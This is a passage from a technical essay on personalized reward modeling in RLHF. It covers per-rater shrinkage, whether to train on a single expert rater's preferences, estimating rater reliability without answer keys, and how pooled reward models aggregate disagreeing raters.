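W is how much the model's loss varies across one rater's comparisons, B is how much the average loss varies across raters, and g depends on how certain the developer wants to be. More comparisons per rater reduce only the W term, while more raters reduce both terms. If W and B are equal, 1,000 raters with 10 comparisons each give a bound about a third as large as 100 raters with 100 each.

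That is good advice for learning the shared features, but it can leave the model with a poor estimate of the reference rater. A developer who plans to use the specialist's reward needs many comparisons from the specialist, because nobody else's choices can show how this specialist weighs comfort against accuracy. Collecting them is feasible for one person but much harder when the policy uses per-user rewards, because the model then needs a separate estimate for each user.

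### Shrinking towards the population

When raters supply little data, using the population's estimate for all of them gives stable predictions that are systematically wrong for unusual raters, which statisticians call bias. Fitting each rater separately removes this bias but adds variance, because a few odd choices can change the estimate drastically. With two comparisons and two weights, logistic regression can fail to converge. If a set of weights reproduces both choices, doubling the weights improves the fit, so the fitting procedure keeps increasing them and the model's predictions become far too confident.

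Shrinkage is a compromise between the two:

estimate for a rater = ω · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (population estimate), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance between raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's own estimate. As the rater supplies more data, V falls, so ω rises from 0 towards 1. If raters hardly differ, τ² is small and every rater's estimate stays near the population's.

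Raj applies this to the scores from 0 to 100 that PRISM participants gave to responses. PEBS, which stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, starts from an ordinary pooled reward model r(x, y) and predicts rater j's score as

a_j · r(x, y) + b_j.

The slope a_j accounts for how much of the scale a rater uses, and the baseline b_j accounts for how high or low they score overall. PEBS fits both numbers to each rater's own scores, then shrinks them towards the population's values, without changing the reward model.

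Raj estimates that raters' baselines in PRISM have a variance of 115.7, and that single scores scatter around the population's line with a standard deviation of 23.5. For a rater with five scores, V is about 23.5² / 5 = 110, so ω is 0.51. If the baseline estimated from those scores alone is 20 points above the population's, PEBS shrinks the difference to about 10 points. With 20 scores and the same average, ω is 0.81 and the difference shrinks only to about 16 points.

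On held-out scores from 1,394 people, the root mean squared error was 25.52 points with one line for the whole population, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with separate lines and shrinkage. Raj reports the last result as an 8.58% reduction in error. Separate lines alone reduced the error by 7.02%, so most of the gain came from distinguishing between raters. The reduction fell to 5.88% in a stricter test that held out whole conversations.

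Shrinkage matters more for people who have given very few scores. Separate lines needed about 20 scores per rater to match the population's line, while PEBS beat the population's line with as few as five. At around three scores PEBS did worse than the population's line, and Raj recommends not using it below five. He also warns that it pulls raters with few scores most strongly towards the average, which is a problem if those raters come disproportionately from minorities. He found that PEBS helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Knowing which groups people belonged to could not replace having their own scores. Of six characteristics, including age, region and politics, only gender was clearly related to the baseline, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

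PEBS improves predictions of the scores people give, but as long as a_j is positive, it ranks responses for every rater exactly as the pooled model does. The proportion of pairs predicted correctly was 68.34% both with the population's line and with PEBS. PEBS alone therefore can't represent the disagreement between the specialist and the ordinary raters, and the same response would score highest under every rater setting.

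Much of the improvement also has no effect on a policy trained for one rater. Shrinking only the baselines reduced the error by 7.46%, and a baseline is a constant added to the rater's reward. The slope does affect the policy, as a change in β would. Baselines could matter for maximin, since scores contain some information about levels of reward, but a group with a low baseline may simply mark more strictly.

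### How accurate the predictions are

Getting the order right for each person has proved difficult. In PRISM, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several methods on 1,287 people. They trained on half the people and used the others as newcomers, from whom the model saw half of each person's data before predicting the rest. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, ran a similar comparison with a much smaller language model. The table gives the percentage of PRISM choices that each method predicted, averaged over familiar and new people:

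| Method | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| Code inferred from comparisons | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Mixture of typical raters | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Weighted shared features | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Written persona | 64.4 | not tested |
| The paper's own method | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Most of the earlier methods did no better than ignoring who the rater was. The two new methods both start from weighted features and are designed to make better use of a few comparisons. Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns good starting weights. Each round of training takes two people, adjusts each person's weights by one step on a tenth of their comparisons, and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the features so that one step will work better next time, with extra emphasis on people whose choices the model predicts badly.

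The gain over a shared model is smaller than it looks in the table, because the version that scored 65.3% was built on a newer pretrained reward model than most of the baselines were. When built on the older one, the method scored 64.9%, half a point above the shared model.

Lee and colleagues represent each person by a range of plausible preferences instead of a single set of weights. The range is wider for people who have made few comparisons or whose choices follow no clear pattern, and the method makes more cautious predictions for them. This improved accuracy by 1.7 points over a shared model, but it had a larger effect on calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. The average mismatch on PRISM fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Calibration matters for policy training because, at β = 1, predicting a reward difference of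 4 when the true difference is 1 makes the policy's odds about 20 times (e³) too extreme.

On synthetic raters with very diverse tastes, Lee and colleagues' method predicted 95.3% of choices, against 90.4% for a shared model. PReF, another method based on weighted features, predicted 94.4% of choices by raters it had trained on but only 81.1% for new raters, which was worse than the shared model. High accuracy on known raters is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will serve new users.

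The low scores on PRISM probably reflect noise in the raters' choices as well as poor modeling of the raters. If people go against their own usual choice one time in five, as the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests, even a perfect model would score only 80%. Noise also makes it hard to tell whom a model serves worst. Cai and colleagues report about 38% accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, well below chance. But if everyone had ten test comparisons, roughly half of the 19 per person in Raj's data, and the model was right 65% of the time for each person, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% through bad luck alone. The 38% figure is therefore not clear evidence that the model captures some people's preferences worse than others'.

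*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this noise by constructing responses that fit or ignore what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it, and human annotators checked both.

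Gemini 3 Flash was again the best reward model, picking the right response at most 75.94% of the time. It had no information about the user, so this figure measures how well general judgment can substitute for knowing the user. Some of this accuracy may also come from differences in quality, because annotators rated the chosen responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. When Gemini was given the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

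A good written profile can therefore be enough, at least when it addresses the question at hand, but producing one is difficult. Ma and colleagues found that pasting a user's past posts into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the posts into a predicted list improved accuracy, often beyond what the reward models achieved without any profile, but it remained far below their accuracy with the real list. Reward models designed for personalization didn't do better than general ones, though the test put them at a disadvantage because no user had made more than one comparison.

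### What policy training does with a thin estimate

All these accuracies were measured on responses chosen for a test. Policy training demands more of a reward model because it moves the policy towards whichever responses score highest, including ones unlike any the rater has judged.

Suppose a new rater has compared only short responses that differ by at most 20 words. Their choices give almost no evidence of how they feel about length, so with shrinkage their weight on it stays close to the population's, say +0.5 for every 100 words. But this rater actually dislikes long answers, and the correct weight is −0.5. On the pairs they judged, the mistake changes the reward difference by at most 0.2, so a test on similar pairs would hardly detect it. If the policy produces a response 600 words longer, however, the model adds 3 points when it should subtract 3. At β = 1, training then multiplies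 the odds of the long response by about 20 when it should divide them by 20.

The error grows in proportion to how far a response lies outside the rater's experience. Training then makes the error worse by favouring responses whose scores are too high, which is known as over-optimization. Shrinkage prevents the weight on length from being far too high or too low, as it might have been otherwise, but the policy then learns what the population likes about length even though the reward model is set to the specialist. A larger β limits the damage but makes the policy less distinctive.

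Some evidence suggests that an estimate of a rater's preferences based on few comparisons can still be useful when the policy stays close to the model it started from. Barreto and colleagues had two language models write 40 responses to each prompt, then chose the best with a reward model fitted to 30 of a synthetic rater's comparisons. As the number of candidates grew, the rater's true preferences more often favoured this model's choices over a pooled model's, even though the responses came from different language models than the training data. Lee and colleagues also found that their method chose better responses for PRISM users who had supplied only three to five comparisons. But choosing among candidates this way, called best-of-N, can only return a response that an ordinary model has already written.

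Ma and colleagues found that a reward model can improve results when used to choose among responses but worsen them when used for training. They used each of six general reward models first to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and then to train that model by reinforcement learning, with no penalty for drifting from its original behavior. A larger language model scored the results against each user's list. Choosing among responses improved the scores with every reward model, but training left some policies worse than the original model. With one reward model, choosing raised the score on arts questions from 0.123 to 0.150, while training lowered it to 0.007. With two others, training produced much better results than choosing did. These were general reward models, and a penalty might have prevented the worst results.

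In a small experiment closer to this question, Raj trained a policy on PRISM with and without the PEBS correction. Once the policy reached a KL divergence of 1 from its starting model, the uncorrected reward collapsed but the corrected reward did not. PEBS doesn't reorder responses, so its advantage may come more from rescaling the reward, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, than from modeling the raters more accurately.

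None of these experiments varies how much data the model has on one rater and then trains a policy on that rater's reward. This would be easy to try with Barreto and colleagues' synthetic raters, whose true rewards are known. A developer could fit the same rater with 5, 50 and 500 comparisons, train a policy on each version at several values of β, and record both the predicted and the true reward. Each version could be trusted up to the point where the true reward starts to fall while the predicted reward keeps rising. Training a policy on the pooled reward as well would show whether the rater's own comparisons had made any difference. With human raters, the same people would have to come back and judge what the policies wrote.

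## What happens when the model is set to one expert?

A developer can set a rater-conditioned reward model to one expert without asking that expert to rate everything. The developer first collects comparisons from many raters, including the expert, and records who made each one. They fit r(x, y, u) to all the comparisons, then pick the expert as the reference rater u*. They check that the model predicts the expert's held-out choices better than a pooled model does. If it does, they train the policy as usual, using r(x, y, u*) to score every response. The other raters' comparisons help the model learn what responses are like, but the policy is rewarded only according to the expert's predicted preferences.

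The simpler alternative is to fit an ordinary reward model to the expert's comparisons alone, but this leaves much less data. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and backs its claims with quotations. Its reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs of answers from 113 people, an average of about 290 pairs each. 290 pairs are probably too few to teach a large network which qualities of an answer matter, but plenty for fitting one person's weights on shared features.

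*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives a statistical reason for keeping weaker raters. Suppose each rater reports the true value plus a random error. A rater's precision is one divided by the variance of that error. If the developer averages the reports with weights proportional to precision, the precision of the average is the sum of the raters' precisions. A specialist with a precision of 1 and four ordinary raters with 0.25 each give a total of 2, so the combined estimate has half the variance of the specialist's alone.

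This argument requires everyone's errors to centre on zero. In the tablets example, the four ordinary raters all err towards reassurance, so averaging in their reports would pull the estimate away from the truth. A rater-conditioned model needs only a weaker assumption: that the features that explain the others' choices also explain the expert's. The model can learn to recognise reassurance from the ordinary raters' choices, even though they like it and the specialist doesn't. But if only the specialist notices whether a response mentions a dangerous drug interaction, the model can't learn to detect this from anyone else's choices. Sharing data therefore helps least with what only the expert can see, which is often the reason for choosing an expert.

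### Choosing the rater

Credentials are the easiest way to choose an expert. They show that someone knows a field, but not that they read chatbot responses carefully. GopherCite's raters all had at least an undergraduate degree and spoke English as their first language. Menick and colleagues had 100 of them judge 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged, and only 24 agreed with the researchers closely enough to join the project.

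Credentials in the relevant field may matter more. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators' scores agreed with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators' scores did so about 64% of the time. Setting the model to an expert could therefore change the outcome. But in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. If Yan and colleagues' experts agreed no more often than that, an ordinary annotator matched an expert about as often as another expert would have.

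A developer can also test raters against labels that someone has checked. Menick and colleagues called raters who passed their test "super raters". To pass, a rater had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties, on each of three judgments: whether an answer was plausible, whether its quotation supported it, and which answer was better overall. Three more rounds of testing brought the pool to 113. The super raters supplied all the training data, and the researchers stopped training the reward model when it best predicted the researchers' own ratings on a separate set of questions. The reference rater was in effect the research team, and the super raters applied its judgment to more cases.

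The super raters judged GopherCite's best answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common falsehoods, the training did not make answers more truthful. Menick and colleagues attribute this to their definition of "supported", which doesn't distinguish well between what a document states and what is true. They had told raters to rely only on the quotation they were shown. When raters are selected for applying a standard faithfully, their ratings also reproduce its gaps. Because every rating used in training came from the screened pool, we can't tell from the results how much the screening helped.

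An accuracy score also combines random mistakes with consistent errors from false beliefs, and these affect the policy very differently. Imagine two raters who each choose the better response 75% of the time. Anna always knows which response is better but picks the wrong one at random in a quarter of comparisons. Ben makes no random mistakes, but he holds a false belief about one topic in four and is always wrong there. With enough data, a reward model set to Anna scores the better response higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, in every comparison, because her mistakes are random. A model set to Ben scores the worse response higher on a quarter of topics. Both raters would get the same score on a test against checked labels. Asking them every question twice would distinguish them, since Anna would repeat about 63% of her choices and Ben would repeat all of his.

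### Reliability without an answer key

Often nobody has checked the labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for this problem in patient records, where several observers record the same fact about a patient and no one knows the right answer. The model estimates the right answers and the observers' error rates together.

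Let w_l be the share of items whose right answer is l, and let C_u(l, c) be the probability that rater u answers c when the right answer is l. The table of these probabilities for one rater is called a confusion matrix. The model assumes that raters err independently once the right answer is fixed. Estimation starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's answer to each item, and then alternates between two updates.

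The first update uses the current error rates to find the probability that l is the right answer to item j:

q_j(l) ∝ w_l · Πᵤ C_u(l, answer that u gave to j).

The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's error rates:

C_u(l, c) = (sum of q_j(l) over items where u answered c) / (sum of q_j(l) over all items that u answered),

and sets w_l to the average of q_j(l). The program repeats both until the numbers stop changing.

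With five possible answers, the full model has 20 free numbers for each rater, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets. For choices between two responses in random order, a simpler version with one accuracy p_u per rater is usually enough. Each rater's vote then moves the log-odds that a response is the better one by ln( p_u / (1 − p_u) ). A specialist with 95% accuracy contributes 2.94, which outweighs four opposing raters with 60% accuracy, who contribute 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. If the four were 70% accurate, they would contribute 3.39 together and outweigh the specialist.

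It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy when nobody knows the answers. Two independent raters agree either when both are right or when both are wrong. If A_ab is how often raters a and b agree, it follows that

2A_ab − 1 = (2p_a − 1)(2p_b − 1).

Suppose a and b agree 66% of the time, a and c 58%, and b and c 54%. The three left-hand sides are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p_a − 1)² = 0.64, so p_a is 90%. The same steps give 70% for b and 60% for c. But 10%, 30% and 40% would fit equally well, since the agreement rates would be the same if all three people were usually wrong. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses agreement among three groups of raters to find good starting values, because the updates can otherwise settle on a poor solution. Its proof that the result is close to the best possible assumes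 that raters in each group are, on average, more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

The method can find an expert even when most raters are poor. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example where most raters are spammers. Adding raters never makes majority voting reliable, while Dawid and Skene's estimate quickly converges on the truth. Raykar and colleagues extended the model to learn a classifier at the same time, and tested it on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms that had been diagnosed by biopsy. With one simulated expert and seven simulated novices, the inferred labels had an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.872 for majority voting. AUC is the probability that a random cancerous case gets a higher score than a random benign one.

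The simulated radiologists erred independently, as the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the inferred labels scored 0.944 and majority voting scored 0.937. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't always independent, since nearly everyone recognises an advanced cancer.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for choosing an expert. Suppose the four ordinary raters always vote together, and the specialist disagrees with them on 30% of comparisons because the ordinary raters prefer reassuring answers. Starting from the majority's answers, the method estimates that the ordinary raters are 100% accurate and the specialist is 70% accurate, and the next round doesn't change these estimates. A better starting point wouldn't help, because the method assumes that raters make errors independently, and four such raters who were often wrong would sometimes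 disagree with each other. The method can easily discount spammers because their errors are scattered, but it can't distinguish a shared misconception from agreement on the correct answer.

Outside information can help estimate an expert's accuracy. Raykar and colleagues let a developer state in advance how far to trust a particular expert. When each expert has a single accuracy, this amounts to adding imaginary test items to that expert's record. If the developer credits the specialist with 18 correct answers out of 20, and the specialist then matches the inferred answers on 35 of 50 comparisons, the estimated accuracy rises from 70% to only 76%. More comparisons would further reduce the prior's effect. Checked labels give the estimate a firmer basis. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code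 comments, and 400 human labels to set the starting estimates of their error rates. With only two annotators and one accuracy each, agreement alone would have given one equation for two unknowns.

The method also assumes that every comparison has a right answer. If a rater prefers gentle answers and most others prefer blunt ones, the method counts the difference as that rater's error. Developers can therefore use these reliability scores to find someone who judges facts well, but on matters of taste the most typical rater gets the highest score.

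### The luckiest of a hundred raters

The top score on a test overstates how accurate that rater is. If 100 raters are all 75% accurate and each answers 50 test items, one person's score varies by about 6 percentage points by chance. The best of the 100 will score 89% on average, and about half the time someone will get at least 45 out of 50. A developer who sets the reward model to that person would expect 90% accuracy, but the rater's true accuracy is still 75%.

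The simplest correction is to retest the winner on items that weren't used to select it. Its average score on the second test is 75%, and with 200 new items the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The developer must not use the second test to choose again, because the same luck would then bias that score too.

Shrinkage corrects the estimate without a second test. Chance alone would give the scores a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 / 50 = 0.00375. If the 100 raters' scores have a variance of 0.00625, the remaining 0.0025 comes from real differences in accuracy, which have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The weight on a rater's own score is then 0.0025 / 0.00625 = 0.4, so a rater who scored 90% has an estimated accuracy of 75 + 0.4 × 15 = 81%.

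Shrinkage can change which rater comes first only when raters take tests of different lengths. A rater who scored 88% on 500 items has an estimated accuracy of about 86%, well ahead of the rater who scored 90% on 50. Selection is still worth doing when raters differ in true accuracy. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across raters, the top scorer on the 50-item test would have a true accuracy of around 83%, 8 points above the typical rater.

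GopherCite's first test had only 20 comparisons, so a rater needed about 17 matches to reach 85%. A rater whose true agreement rate was 75% would reach that 23% of the time, and one whose true rate was exactly 85% would fall short 35% of the time. Raters also had to pass on plausibility and support, which made lucky passes rarer, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why 24 people passed. But a test this short can't reliably separate an 85% rater from a 75% one, and some of the super raters were probably ordinary raters who got lucky.

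### A rater better than any in the data

If even the best rater makes mistakes, a developer might try to construct a better one. Reward features represent each rater as a set of weights, so the developer can look for a direction in which the weights change as raters become more accurate, for example by measuring each rater's accuracy on checked items and fitting a linear model that predicts accuracy from the weights. The developer then starts from the best rater's weights and moves further in that direction.

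In the tablets example, the ordinary raters have weights of 1 on comfort and 0 on accuracy, and the specialist has weights of 0 and 1. Going from the ordinary raters to the specialist lowers the comfort weight by 1 and raises the accuracy weight by 1. Another step of the same size in the same direction gives a constructed rater with weights of −1 and 2. A new response, D, calls the user a fool for asking and then gives the same correct facts as B. It scores −4 on comfort and 3 on accuracy.

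| Response | Ordinary rater | Specialist | Constructed rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures and agrees | 4 | −3 | −10 |
| B: corrects bluntly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| C: urges a talk with the doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D: insults, then corrects | −4 | 3 | 10 |

The constructed rater is better at rejecting A, but it ranks the insult first. No real rater preferred D to B. The specialist cared about accuracy and was indifferent to comfort, but the extra step made the constructed rater dislike comfort. At β = 1, training would multiply the odds of D over B by e⁴, or about 55.

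The developer can't detect this mistake from the raters' comparisons. Every comparison came from a real person, so the developer has no held-back choices by the constructed rater to test predictions against, and the model's accuracy on real raters is the same however far the developer extrapolates. Checked facts could show that the constructed rater rejects false claims more reliably, but B and D contain the same facts and would get the same mark.

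A developer could test the direction by hiding the most accurate tenth of raters, learning the direction from the rest, and checking whether a step along it predicts the hidden raters' choices. Success would justify extrapolating from average raters to good ones. It would be much weaker evidence for extrapolating past the best rater, because the qualities that distinguish good raters from average raters may not be the qualities the best raters lack.

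Combining raters is a safer way to surpass them, as Raykar and colleagues' mammogram experiment shows. In a version with two simulated experts and three novices, the better expert detected 90% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of benign cases, which gives an AUC of 0.925. The labels inferred from all five raters, with help from measurements of the images, scored 0.991 against biopsy results. The combined labels were more accurate than any single rater's because the raters' independent errors partly cancelled out, so the method didn't have to extend a trend beyond the raters. The biopsies could also have exposed a failure, but most questions that people ask a chatbot have no comparable outside check.

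### What one person's judgment brings with it

The best argument for a reference rater is a case like the tablets, where most raters make the same mistake and a specialist knows the right answer. A developer who has independent grounds for trusting the specialist, such as training in the field and a good record on checked items, can set the reward model to that person. This cuts the share of responses that endorse stopping the tablets from 59.4% to 0.2%.

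Setting the reward model to one specialist also brings in everything else that shapes that specialist's ratings. This specialist gives B a 3 and C a 2, perhaps because the specialist has concluded that vague advice leads patients to give up treatment, or perhaps out of impatience with long answers. The reward model learns the preference either way. If the specialist has an outdated belief about a drug, the reward includes no other expert's opinion to counter it. A panel of experts might catch such an error, but combining their ratings creates problems of its own.

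The problem is worse outside the expert's field. Raykar and colleagues note that even among radiologists, some are particularly good at detecting certain kinds of lesion. A policy also gets questions about tenancy law and requests for condolence letters, and the blood pressure specialist may never have rated responses to either. The reward model still scores these responses, as if the specialist weighed comfort and accuracy the same way there as in medicine. The policy could therefore learn to write condolence letters that the specialist would find cold. For these prompts, the developer has no expert judgment and may not have an accurate prediction of the specialist's taste either.

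Whether an expert should settle questions of value is more contested. Coyne allows that when raters provide evidence about sensitive or difficult values, developers should prioritize people with relevant expertise or good judgment, and may exclude others. Someone who has spent years on end-of-life care has probably heard most of the objections to their view and seen what follows from different choices, so their answer is closer to careful judgment than the first reaction of a rater who has thirty seconds. A policy trained on one coherent view is also less likely to give contradictory advice to people in the same situation.

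Identifying the expert is hard on questions of value where informed people still disagree, because the "checked" labels come from someone who already holds a view. A test of moral expertise may therefore select people who agree with whoever wrote it. Coyne holds that developers shouldn't treat ratings as evidence at all where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter.

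Coyne also objects on legitimacy grounds. A developer who imposes their own judgment on such questions risks elitism and paternalism, and the same could be said of a developer who imposes a chosen expert's judgment. Coyne would consult the public even in some cases where a factual answer exists. For example, he would ask them whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, and he argues that declining raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Experts can also miss harms that are obvious to the people who suffer them, so Coyne argues for raters from varied backgrounds. He draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that some knowledge depends on one's social position.

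Responsibility is another concern. A company that defers to an expert can tell critics that it had good reason not to interfere with the expert's judgments. Coyne warns that this defense is misleading if the company kept much of the control, for example by screening candidates until one agreed with it. He is less concerned about style, because he thinks a company is entitled to decide how its own product talks. On that view, a company could set the model to one rater whose tone it likes without claiming that the rater is right.

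An expert's choices are rarely labelled by whether they reflect facts, values or style. The specialist may prefer B to A because of both medical knowledge and a liking for bluntness, and r(x, y, u*) rewards the policy for both.

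## What does averaging across raters give?

Averaging across raters keeps any one person's outdated belief or impatience from determining what the policy writes. But developers can average in three ways, and these can favour different responses.

A developer can compute each rater's reward for a response and use the average reward. They can instead average the vectors that represent the raters and set the model to the resulting mean rater. Or they can fit a pooled reward model to all the comparisons, ignoring who made each one.

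The average reward equals the mean rater's reward whenever reward is linear in the rater vector, as it is with reward features:

(1/n) · Σᵤ ( w_u · f(x, y) ) = ( (1/n) · Σᵤ w_u ) · f(x, y).

In the tablets example, the mean rater weights comfort at 0.8 and accuracy at 0.2. Its reward for Response A is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, the same as the average of the five rewards. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this identity, which lets a developer replace any number of raters with one set of weights.

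If the reward is not linear in the rater's vector, the mean rater's reward can differ from the average of the raters' rewards. Suppose a rater's vector is a single number, their ideal answer length, and their reward is 4 at that length but almost 0 for answers 200 words longer or shorter. One rater wants 100 words and another wants 500. The mean rater wants 300 words and gives a 300-word answer a 4, although both real raters give it almost 0. The average reward is highest for answers of 100 or 500 words, which score about 2 each. This could happen in any model that feeds a rater's code through a neural network, as Poddar and colleagues' does. There may also be no real rater near the mean code, which would leave the developer with no comparisons to check the model's predictions against. With such a model, averaging the rewards is safer than using the mean code.

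### How a pooled model ranks responses

Standard RLHF uses a pooled reward model, trained on all raters' comparisons together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the data as well as it can predicts the same number of wins for each response as that response actually had. So if all the responses face the same mix of opponents, those that win more often must get higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any reward.

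Shirali and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The table compares the average reward with the Borda count in the tablets example, first with the original rewards and then with the specialist's rewards doubled. The Borda figures assume that each response is compared with the other two equally often.

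| Response | Average reward | Average reward, specialist doubled | Borda count | Borda count, specialist doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures and agrees | 2.6 | 2.0 | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| B: corrects bluntly | 0.6 | 1.2 | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| C: urges a talk with the doctor | 2.0 | 2.4 | 52.6% | 51.2% |

Doubling the specialist's rewards gives C the highest average reward instead of A, but A still comes first in the pooled ranking. A would stay first even if the specialist's rewards were a thousand times larger. The specialist is only one rater in five and already rejects A almost every time, so larger rewards can hardly lower A's win rate any further.

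The pooled model does not reflect the doubling of the specialist's rewards. This leaves out something important if the rewards doubled because the specialist cares more about the answer, but it may be right if the specialist only became more consistent.

Giving consistent raters more influence has some merit. If a rater picks the better response with probability p, their reward difference is ln( p / (1 − p) ), which is also the weight that the best weighted vote would give a rater with accuracy p. Averaging rewards therefore weights raters by accuracy, as long as all their mistakes are random. It can backfire with a rater like Ben, who makes no random mistakes but is always wrong about one topic. If his reward difference on that topic is 4 and Anna's is 1.1, it takes four raters like Anna to outvote him.

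Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the pooled ranking and the average reward disagree about taste. Three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Likes long | Likes short | Slightly prefers medium | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

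The average reward favours short and long summaries equally, while a pooled model ranks medium summaries first. The user who likes long summaries prefers long to medium by 3 points and medium to short by only 1. A 3-point preference wins 95% of comparisons and a 1-point preference wins 73%, so the preference that is three times as strong wins only 22 percentage points more often. Medium summaries win many comparisons through these mild preferences.

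The margin is tiny, and at β = 1 a policy trained on the pooled reward would write the three lengths almost equally often. It's also not obvious that the average serves these users better. A policy that wrote short summaries half the time and long ones the other half would give the two types with strong tastes an average reward of 2 instead of 1, but the third type would get 0.

A more practical problem is that a pooled ranking depends on which responses the developer showed raters. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three responses have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives, the pooled model ranks the second response highest, which matches the average rewards. At 4%, it ranks the first highest. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions won't correct the ranking.

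To see how often this could matter, they estimated rewards for groups of respondents in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the pooled ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them. These are survey answers, not chatbot responses, but a rate of one in five suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. The tablets example isn't affected, because A has a higher win rate than either of the other responses against every possible opponent.

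### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer reading about other topics to reading about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts low-income students badly.

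Suppose that 80% of users prefer other content by 1 point, and the remaining 20%, who are low-income students, prefer to hear about the grant by 5 points. The average reward is 0.2 points higher for mentioning the grant. But the grant wins only 41% of comparisons, so a pooled model ranks it below the other content. Even if the low-income students preferred it by 50 points, it would win less than 42%.

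Now take a second population in which everyone is alike and picks the grant 41% of the time. Other content has the higher average reward in that population. If each person makes only one comparison, data from the two populations look the same, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether the grant has the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that without information about who made which comparison, nobody can learn the ranking by average reward, however much data they collect.

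Two choices from each person are enough to start telling such populations apart. If a developer put the same choice to each person twice, a person in the uniform population would pick the grant both times with probability 0.41², or about 17%. In the mixed population the probability is about 25%, because low-income students nearly always repeat their choice. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to train a model that predicts both choices together. They estimate from it how much people's reward differences vary, and use that estimate to correct DPO. The correction is approximate, and it doesn't require knowing anything else about the person.

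Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which every type of user judges every pair. They prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style method that reliably finds the best policy for the average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree, though these are the comparisons that a developer who cares about disagreement would most want to keep. They recommend instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the results, which a rater-conditioned model makes possible.

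The practical gain may be modest. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who liked long, short or medium-length text, and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model as a reward model. After training on pooled comparisons, the model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

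### How much a policy can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by the value users get from responses. They score each response's value to each user from 0 to 1, and assume the same consistency parameter k for everyone. Multiplying a difference in value by k gives the difference in reward.

A method's distortion is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average value they could have had.

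If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

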